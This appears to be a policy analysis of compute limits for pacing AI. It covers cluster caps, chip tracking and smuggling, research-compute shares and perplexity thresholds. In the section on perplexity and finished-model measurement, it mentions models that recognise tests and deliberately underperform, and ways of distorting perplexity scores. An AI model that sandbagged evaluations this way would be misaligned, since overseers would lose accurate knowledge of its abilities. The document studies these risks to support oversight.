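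Cheaper chips don't shorten the two years, because the formula doesn't include price. In ten years a single chip may be as fast as 16 H100s, but it would count as 16 H100-equivalents and still need two years to reach the cap.

Shorter number formats could reduce the delay because the two limits treat them differently. The cluster limit multiplies a chip's speed by the length of its numbers in bits, so on chips built for 4-bit arithmetic, a cluster at the limit can perform twice as many 4-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones. The training cap counts a 4-bit operation the same as an 8-bit one, so a 4-bit run on that cluster would reach 10^24 operations in one year.

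The delay gives the authorities time to find the run. Suppose they have a 50% chance each year of discovering any illegal run in progress. A run that takes two years then has a 25% chance of finishing, while one that takes a month has a 94% chance.

### The price of a cluster at the limit

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals owned that many. If hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, equally fast hardware will cost about $36,000 in 2035, roughly the price of a new car. If it improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, the hardware will cost $9,300. If the number of people who can afford something grows as fast as its price falls, about 14 times as many people could own such a cluster in 2035 at the slower rate, and 54 times as many at the faster one.

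Each of these owners would still need two years to break a fixed cap, but the authorities would have to stop all of them. With the same 50% chance of discovery each year, one owner who tries has a 25% chance of success. If ten try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%.

More people with no interest in breaking the cap would also own computers above the cluster limit. If AI chips keep doubling in speed every 2.3 years, a single new chip will match 16 H100s in about 2031, nine years after the H100's release, and its buyer will have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft's ban on research into faster chips could delay this.

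Governments could raise the cluster limit to spare ordinary owners. To keep the price of the largest unmonitored cluster at $500,000, they would have to raise the limit by 30% a year, to about 220 H100-equivalents after ten years. A cluster that fast would reach 10^24 operations in 53 days. To preserve the two-year delay, governments would also have to raise the training cap, to 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

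### A cluster limit for a falling cap

If governments lower the training cap, they have to lower the cluster limit by the same factor to keep the two-year delay. The table assumes that the cap falls by a factor of three each year and that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3.

| Years after the start | Training cap | Cluster limit that keeps the two-year delay, in H100s | Price of a cluster at that limit | Delay if the limit stays at 16 H100s |
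|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | $500,000 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | $128,000 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | $33,000 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | $8,400 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 | $2,200 | 9 days |

The cluster limit drops below one H100 after two and a half years. In the fourth year it reaches a fifth of an H100, which good gaming computers already exceed. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year and the cap is lowered at the same rate, the limit drops below one H100 after 14 months. At the slow rate of 1.57 times a year, this takes six years.

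The drafters expect that the technical body may have to lower the cluster limit, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. Halving the limit makes up for less than eight months of progress at the threefold rate.

### How detection depends on size

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because they thought a lower one would be increasingly infeasible to enforce. Their appendix sets out how quickly governments should find clusters of each size after the agreement begins.

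| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for finding it | Difficulty, according to the drafters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |
| 1 | 32 years | None | No search planned |

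For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time when a cluster that size could first break the cap, so the deadlines would be too late if the cap were lower. If the cap were a third as high when the search began, 100 chips could break it after 39 days, two months before the deadline for finding them.

The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The appendix, however, allows two years for the smallest clusters, which seems more realistic. Negotiators would have to decide which deadline applies.

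Larger clusters are easier to find because chips turn electricity into heat, which has to be removed. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, treats cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. It finds that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but that detection "becomes intractable as the threshold falls". It also cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide (70% confidence interval), few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The estimate covers only buildings that somebody has labelled as data centres.

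Satellite images are useful partly because authorities don't have to trust the owner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because building permits and company announcements are not reliable enough alone. But 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, far too little to identify them from satellite images or power records. To find clusters that small, authorities can require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with sales records, offer to buy chips, run undercover operations and reward whistleblowers.

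Most of these methods work best for a government that searches its own country in good faith. Foreign inspectors need to know that the government itself isn't hiding anything. Under the draft, a country that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Both the United States and China have to approve the visit, so either could veto one on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country still wouldn't know what was in the building.

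### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

Outsiders can locate much of this computing power without special access. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, mapped from satellite images and permits, with an estimated 44% of the world total. Tracing owners is easier than finding sites. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million have no known owner, and most of them probably sit in ordinary businesses that have never had a reason to announce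 them.

Scher and colleagues and Barnett both argue that the number of chips enforcers can't see matters more than the share big companies own. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 220,000, enough for nearly 14,000 clusters at the draft's limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the share that governments can't trace stays constant, the number of untraced chips will grow with the total.

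### Smuggled chips

American export controls on AI chips provide the best recent evidence of how many chips can escape official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about 3% of the world total and roughly a third of China's. That would be enough for about 41,000 clusters at the draft's limit.

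Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted from legal sales, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated the number of dealers in China and how much each one sold. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend heavily on guesses about undetected diversion. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

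A few large cases account for most of the known chips. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

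Comparing two countries' trade statistics can reveal tens of thousands of missing chips, but it can't detect a discrepancy as small as 16 chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Small purchases sometimes leave traces. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost about $30,000 each, close to the drafters' price, and 56 would be enough for three and a half clusters at the limit. The buyers were public institutions that had to record their contracts, so private buyers would probably be harder to find. C4ADS concludes that governments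 should keep checking who has the chips after the sale.

Enforcement under a treaty could work better than these figures suggest. Reselling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so American investigators get little help there. If China signed the agreement, its police would presumably look for the same dealers. But export controls only have to keep most chips out of one country, while the cluster limit has to stop people from assembling even small groups of chips anywhere.

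### New chips and chips already sold

Governments can track new chips much more easily than old ones because few factories make new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make the more advanced chips in 2023. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply of AI chips, but a shortage of this memory limits how many it can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory.

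MIRI's draft would have inspectors track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and would halt production wherever they couldn't. A register would assign every chip an ID and record who holds it until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give each company in the supply chain a reason to check its customers.

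The same paper proposes random audits, on the grounds that a data centre for the largest training runs needs so many chips that auditors would find some missing. Such audits would catch a large diversion but could miss a small one. If auditors check a random 1% of all registered chips, they will almost certainly notice the loss of 1,000 chips. If only 16 are missing, there is an 85% chance that the sample includes none of them. To support the draft's cluster limit, audits would have to cover a much larger share of the chips, and that share would approach 100% as the limit fell.

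Factory records can't show where existing chips are today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year, and that the chips are easy to move and have many civilian uses. Each resale makes the original sales record less useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on the makers' records, after which governments might recall some chips and add monitoring devices. It says a census could reduce untraced computing power to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. That would be a large improvement, but consumer chips themselves become a problem as the cluster limit approaches one H100.

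Old chips wear out, and the drafters put their normal working life at only a few years. If every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, the untracked stock would gradually shrink. But the untracked chips that still worked would be as useful for breaking a fixed cap as they are today. In 2035, 16 working H100s could still perform 10^24 operations in two years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain as the main approach, with searches for secret data centres as a supplement. One reason is that developers can spread a training run over several sites, so limiting each cluster doesn't guarantee a limit on the total. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits,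 but current chips aren't secure enough to resist a determined government. The agreement's drafters expect such mechanisms to need two to five more years of development.

### Costs for ordinary owners

Under the draft, people would still own their chips, but some would have to give up possession of them. Large data centres could stay where they are and accept monitoring. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them to a shared facility and use them over the internet. The drafters think this is not too onerous, because customers of cloud companies already work this way. But it could be a burden for a hospital or an engineering firm that bought its own server to keep its data on the premises.

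Owners would also have less control over their hardware. The government would have to notify the coalition at least two weeks before any transfer of AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the transfer. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Governments would probably have to compensate owners. The drafters suggest that the US government could take chips for public use under the Constitution, which requires it to pay a fair price.

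Inspections could also expose private information. The draft allows less intrusive methods at sites that matter for national security, so an intelligence agency might face fewer visits from foreign inspectors than a private company would. The drafters acknowledge that this different treatment could look unfair and damage the agreement.

These burdens are tolerable while the cluster limit affects mostly companies and universities. With a fixed limit, they reach many more owners as the price of 16 H100-equivalents falls towards that of a car. With a falling limit, they reach households within about four years, because officials would need to know who owns a fast gaming computer and perhaps what runs on it. A government that wanted to watch its citizens for other reasons could also use such a register.

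A less intrusive option would be to register chips even in quantities well below the cluster limit, but inspect only the larger clusters. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees argues that keeping the register would cost little and would let governments extend oversight later if small clusters proved more dangerous than expected. Owners would have to tell the government what they own, but could keep their computers where they are.

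### Losses of control that governments can't reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies each by how easily they could recover from it.

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Governments lose track of existing chips | Algorithms keep improving |
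| States refuse inspections | Governments lose track of new production | A new approach needs far less computing |
| AI companies gain political influence | Training across many sites becomes practical | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Nobody punishes violations | Restrictions on research fail | Someone releases such a model |
| | Society comes to depend on AI | A model spreads and runs without human help |
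| | Power shifts between countries | |

The classification is a judgment, and some of its boundaries are uncertain. The table lists losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but the text adds that this might be effectively irreversible if the hardware were spread very widely. Many chips in a few hidden facilities would be easier to recover, if governments were willing to act. The losses also compound each other, because an untracked cluster becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, even if its owner adds no chips.

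This is a reason to start tracking chips before anyone agrees on a cap. A government that refuses inspectors today can admit them next year, but it may not be able to reconstruct who bought which chips five years ago. Barnett argues that governments also can't tell in advance when it will be too late, because nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much.

Barnett recommends that governments find existing stocks of chips, act against smuggling, and require next-generation chips to report their location in order to work. Governments could also limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them to cloud services. This would slow the spread of chips while still letting small firms rent as much computing power as they need. But it would make those firms more dependent on cloud companies, and three of the largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are among the five companies that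 already own most of the world's AI chips.

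## Limits that do not count operations

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Pacing means delaying when developers reach a given level of capability. Most of the detailed proposals that followed limit how a company divides its computing power, or how capable its models may become, rather than the size of a training run. These proposals apply mainly to a few leading developers, so they do less than MIRI's draft to stop small groups from training dangerous models in secret.

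### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which describes four options for American law. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the leading models. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers.

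A less drastic option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so they would gain little by passing off valuable capabilities research as safety work. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether a project concerned safety. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimum shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

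The law could instead forbid companies from using their newest models for AI research, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Cheaper chips would weaken this rule somewhat, because a company could run more copies of the old model for the same money. The last option is to cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors judge whether a company exceeds the cap. Lifland and colleagues think this would be ideal if it worked, but hard to do competently.

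They also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If so, limits on a few leading companies could delay the spread of capabilities to other groups, though cheaper chips would still help those groups catch up.

### A limit of 15% on capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turned the idea of shares into a more detailed proposal in November. It would limit capabilities research directly, for example to 15% of a company's compute. In its example of a company without a limit, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. In its example of a paced company, about 20% goes to research and 51% to customers.

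They count any computing that helps make AI more capable, even if it also helps safety. This includes training runs, experiments, producing training data and using AI systems to do the research. A developer couldn't avoid the limit by splitting one large experiment into many small ones, as it could under a cap on each training run.

The audit begins with a log of every job on the company's chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the hours it ran, who started the job and which code or data the job used. The company converts the hours to H100-equivalents, uses AI and human judgement to sort the jobs into categories, and estimates how much capacity was idle. It then publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them.

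A longer version on the web, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests a report every two weeks. For each report, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used a tenth of the compute outside capabilities research would have a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. One that used a hundredth would have a 26% chance, but would almost certainly appear within a year.

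*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see do what the company reports, and that the company isn't using any others. A company might secretly rent chips, or have an outside firm do research and pass on the results. Looking for hidden chips is easier for these disclosures than under MIRI's draft, because a leading company would need a great many of them to gain much.

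Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15%, the limit, could be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

### More operations every year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean very fast progress once AI systems improve AI with little human help. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to prepare a more durable arrangement, such as MIRI's agreement.

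The delay is short partly because a fixed share allows more operations as the company's total compute grows. In the table, a hypothetical company starts with a million H100-equivalents and its total grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing. The last column shows the share that would keep research compute at its starting level.

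| Years after the start | Total H100-equivalents | 15% for capabilities research | Share that keeps research constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 150,000 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.5 million | 375,000 | 6% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 940,000 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 15.6 million | 2.3 million | 1% |

Before the limit, at 64%, the company used 640,000 H100-equivalents for research. If s₀ is the old share, s the new one and g the yearly growth in total compute, research returns to its old level after

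ln(s₀ ÷ s) ÷ ln(g) = ln(0.64 ÷ 0.15) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 1.6 years.

From then on, research compute keeps growing, about 19 months behind where it would be without the limit. Under the August proposal, with 5% left over, the company would be 2.8 years behind. If the company bought no more chips than it does now and its compute grew only through better price-performance, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the 15% limit would keep research compute below its old level for 3.6 years.

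Research compute isn't the only thing that determines the pace of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total would slow progress to 52% of its former speed if labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be larger where AI systems do the labour, because the compute they use also counts towards the 15%. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, compared with METR's 80%, arguing that Anthropic must also have expanded its research compute. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

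A fixed share also rewards companies for growing. For every 85 chips that a company adds for its customers, it is allowed to add 15 for research, so it could sell AI below cost to do more research. And the rule sets no maximum for a single training run. With 150,000 H100s at half their rated 8-bit speed, the company in the table could reach 10^27 operations, the limit Aguirre proposed, in 11 weeks.

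Taking compute from capabilities research may not be the best way to provide it for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that could take compute from customers instead. If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. Larsen and Dean, by contrast, would give customers more compute. Gan's percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured, so they are weak evidence against the 15% limit.

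Legislators could lower the share every year to offset the growth in total compute. They could measure that growth from the company's own logs, without having to estimate algorithmic progress.

### Perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would track how well their models predict text, as measured by perplexity after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

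A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, a tester runs the model on text that it didn't see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Log-perplexity is the same thing as the model's average error, which researchers call its loss.

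Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

OpenAI's published figures cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an unreleased model. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that they measure how well the models predict computer code kept out of the training data. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

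*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI much better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki gives no number for the first limit and doesn't say who would enforce it.

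### A limit that adjusts itself

Cheaper chips don't loosen a perplexity limit. A company that could afford a hundred times more compute would still have to stop at the same perplexity. Better pre-training algorithms don't loosen it either, because a developer who uses them reaches the limit with fewer operations.

If reaching the limit takes E operations with today's methods, the largest legal run will be roughly E ÷ A operations once algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of A. If efficiency triples every year and hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, a limit that takes 10^27 operations and about $830 million to reach today would take 4.1 × 10^24 operations and about $920,000 after five years.

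Such a limit would have the same effect as a cap on operations that legislators lowered by a factor of three each year, but nobody would have to estimate the factor. It would account for an advance as large as the transformer from the first day. A company with secret methods would have to stop at the same level as its competitors, even if it needed far less compute to get there. However, the cost of breaking the limit would fall just as fast.

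With a limit on perplexity, enforcers would lose the advance check that makes counting operations attractive. Developers can estimate the final perplexity from smaller runs and watch it during training, so an honest company could stop in time. But an outsider would need access to the model and a secret test text to measure it, because a cloud company's records of chips and hours don't show perplexity.

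### Making the score look worse

Under a perplexity limit, a developer gains by making its model appear to predict badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z but could still do nearly everything else. It assigns a probability of zero to any token with a Z in it, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite.

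A smaller distortion would be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model to reserve 5% of its probability for a token that never appears in the test. Every correct token then gets 95% of the probability it would otherwise have had, which raises log-perplexity by 0.05, from 0.68 to 0.73. The model would appear outside Pachocki's range, and the developer could recover its full ability by ignoring the extra token.

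An auditor would probably notice either trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities return. They worry more about changes that a developer could explain innocently, such as training models to predict several tokens at once, or choosing data that makes the score worse in a way that further training doesn't easily undo.

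The score also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a log-probability of −90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim points out, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference.

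### Progress after pre-training

Perplexity leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to a limit just beyond GPT-4's level, it might still have made most of the progress of those years. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens could explain part of the flat stretch. The score has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict OpenAI much more now.

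Kaplan made this his main objection in his reply for Anthropic on 4 December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a log-perplexity of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower log-perplexity, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

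Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would escape a perplexity limit, using 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 with published parameters. Models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year on the index, while the best such models gained 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a perplexity limit would at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which suggests that OpenAI's use of code isn't a serious problem.

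None of the companies behind these 19 models had to obey a limit. A limit would probably lead them to put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, and the gains at a fixed perplexity could become larger. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with more post-training. Such researchers could then build stronger models despite the limit.

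Kaplan also thinks a shift towards reinforcement learning would be dangerous in itself, because models would be more likely to act against their developers' intentions (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents.

Developers would also keep discovering better algorithms that they couldn't yet use in a larger model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could spend the waiting time on this research. If the limit ended, or a thief passed the algorithms to a company outside the agreement, someone could use them all at once. A fixed cap on operations creates the same kind of overhang, but it lets developers use new algorithms as soon as they find them, within the cap.

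A limit on research compute slows the discovery of these algorithms, but the company still has many chips that it could quickly move back to research. Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They still support a perplexity limit because it would gain time and could become part of a wider standard, but they would prefer one that also restricted research into better pre-training.

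### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan would judge models once all their training is finished. Faisal describes a plan to combine a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, because companies often haven't released their strongest models.

A capability score has the same advantage over an operation count as perplexity, and also includes gains from reinforcement learning. But nobody can test a model until the developer has built it. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises one could deliberately do badly. Perplexity is probably harder to distort than most capability scores, as Davidmanheim argues, so it is still useful as a second measurement.

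Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model for AI research, similar to the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine such a delay with a limit on research compute. The limit would slow progress immediately, while the delay would have more benefits in the long run.

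The table compares the four kinds of limit, including the dollar cap from the ten-year calculations, assuming nobody changes the number in the rule.

| Limit | Does it bind the leaders as compute gets cheaper? | Does it account for better algorithms? | Can anyone check it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Yes, the largest legal run stays the same size | No, the best legal model improves | Yes, from the planned parameters and tokens |
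| Dollars spent on a training run | Only partly, because the same money buys a larger run each year | No, the best legal model improves even faster | Yes, from the planned chip-hours and their price |
| Share of a company's compute | Only partly, because the same share allows more research as the total grows | No, but it slows the research that produces them | Only as a plan, because auditors need logs of actual use |
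| Measured property of the model | Yes, at the same measured level | Yes, though perplexity leaves out gains after pre-training | No, developers can only predict the result |

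## Whether a cap should be lowered over time

Better algorithms are the main reason to lower a cap. Cheaper chips are a weaker reason, because they let more people train the largest legal model without making that model more dangerous. The arguments against lowering a cap are that a stricter limit would be more burdensome to enforce and comply with, and that progress held back by the cap might arrive all at once when it ended.

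### Which way the limits have moved

| Limit | Movement, or pressure to move | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| American export limit on computers | Up, seven times in eight years | Cheaper and faster hardware |
| EU reporting threshold, 10^25 | Unchanged, with a case for raising it as more models cross it | Cheaper hardware and higher spending |
| American reporting threshold, 10^26 | Unchanged, though Anthropic wants 10^25 | Better algorithms |
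| Cost condition in California's SB 1047 | Up, without any decision | Cheaper hardware |
| Yudkowsky's ceiling, and the treaty by Miotti and Wasil | Down | Better algorithms |
| Aguirre's limit, 10^27 | Down, or up after something like a proof of safety | Better algorithms |
| The target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year | Up 58% a year | A plan to slow the growth of training runs |
| MIRI's cap, 10^24 | Down if dangerous models become possible below it | Better algorithms |

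Cheaper hardware has generally led to higher limits, while better algorithms have led people to ask for lower ones. The export limit is the only one in the table that a government has revised. No government has lowered a compute limit because algorithms improved, so nobody knows whether a government would keep lowering its limit year after year against the wishes of its own developers.

Cheaper hardware doesn't change how risky a model at the threshold is, so Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU's AI Act reflects a misunderstanding when it names hardware efficiency as a reason to revise its threshold. They add that raising a reporting threshold to spare small firms means accepting more risk for society. Sparing firms paperwork isn't a reason to raise a cap, because a cap by itself creates none for developers who stay below it.

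### Better algorithms under the same cap

Let D again be the number of operations in the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model. A cap of C operations prevents such models, among developers who obey it, as long as C is below D. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of A each year, D falls by the same factor. Better defences, such as software with fewer security holes, have the opposite effect. If defences raise the effective compute of the weakest dangerous model by a factor of B each year, the cap remains low enough for

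ln(D ÷ C) ÷ ln(A ÷ B)

years.

Suppose D starts at ten times the cap and efficiency triples every year. Without better defences, legislators have 2.1 years before they need to lower the cap. If better defences raise D by half each year (B = 1.5), they have 3.3 years, and afterwards the cap has to fall by half each year instead of by two thirds. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. Defences probably help more against criminals who misuse a model than against a superintelligence that escapes human control, the danger MIRI is concerned about.

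Nobody knows D, but a government can still act on a rough range. Suppose, for illustration, that it thinks D is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^28 operations. If the cap stays at 10^24 and efficiency triples in a year, the chance that the cap has become too high by the end of that year is log 3 ÷ log 10,000, or 12%. If efficiency improves tenfold, the chance is 25%. Each further year at the same rate adds the same amount, until the government lowers the cap or learns more about D. A government that leaves the cap alone is relying on D being far above the cap or on research restrictions keeping A close to one.

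### Cheaper chips and more training runs

Suppose algorithms stood still and only chips got cheaper, so that more people trained equally dangerous models. Let r be the chance that a single permitted run leads to a catastrophe, for example because the owner uses the model to make a weapon, and N the number of such runs in a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is

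1 − (1 − r)^N.

The table starts with 1,000 runs at the cap in 2026. If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and the number of runs grows as fast as their price falls, there will be 13,800 runs in 2036. If the number responds more strongly to price (a = 1.5 in the earlier estimate of possible violators), there will be 51,000.

| Risk per run | 1,000 runs a year | 13,800 runs a year | 51,000 runs a year |
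|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 13% | 40% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.5% |

If each training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a government that tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe a year could allow about 10,000 runs a year. If the annual number of runs grows at the same rate as hardware price-performance, it will reach 10,000 after almost nine years at the slower rate of progress, or after less than six if price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. The government would then have a reason to lower the cap even though no single run had become more dangerous.

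The benefit of lowering the cap depends on how steeply risk rises with compute and on how many developers comply. Suppose that cutting the cap to a tenth makes each legal run 100 times safer, and that one developer in 100 ignores the new limit. The 13,800 runs of 2036 would then carry a total risk of about 0.03% a year instead of 1.4%, and half of the remaining risk would come from the 138 illegal runs. If one developer in five ignored the limit, the total would be 0.3%.

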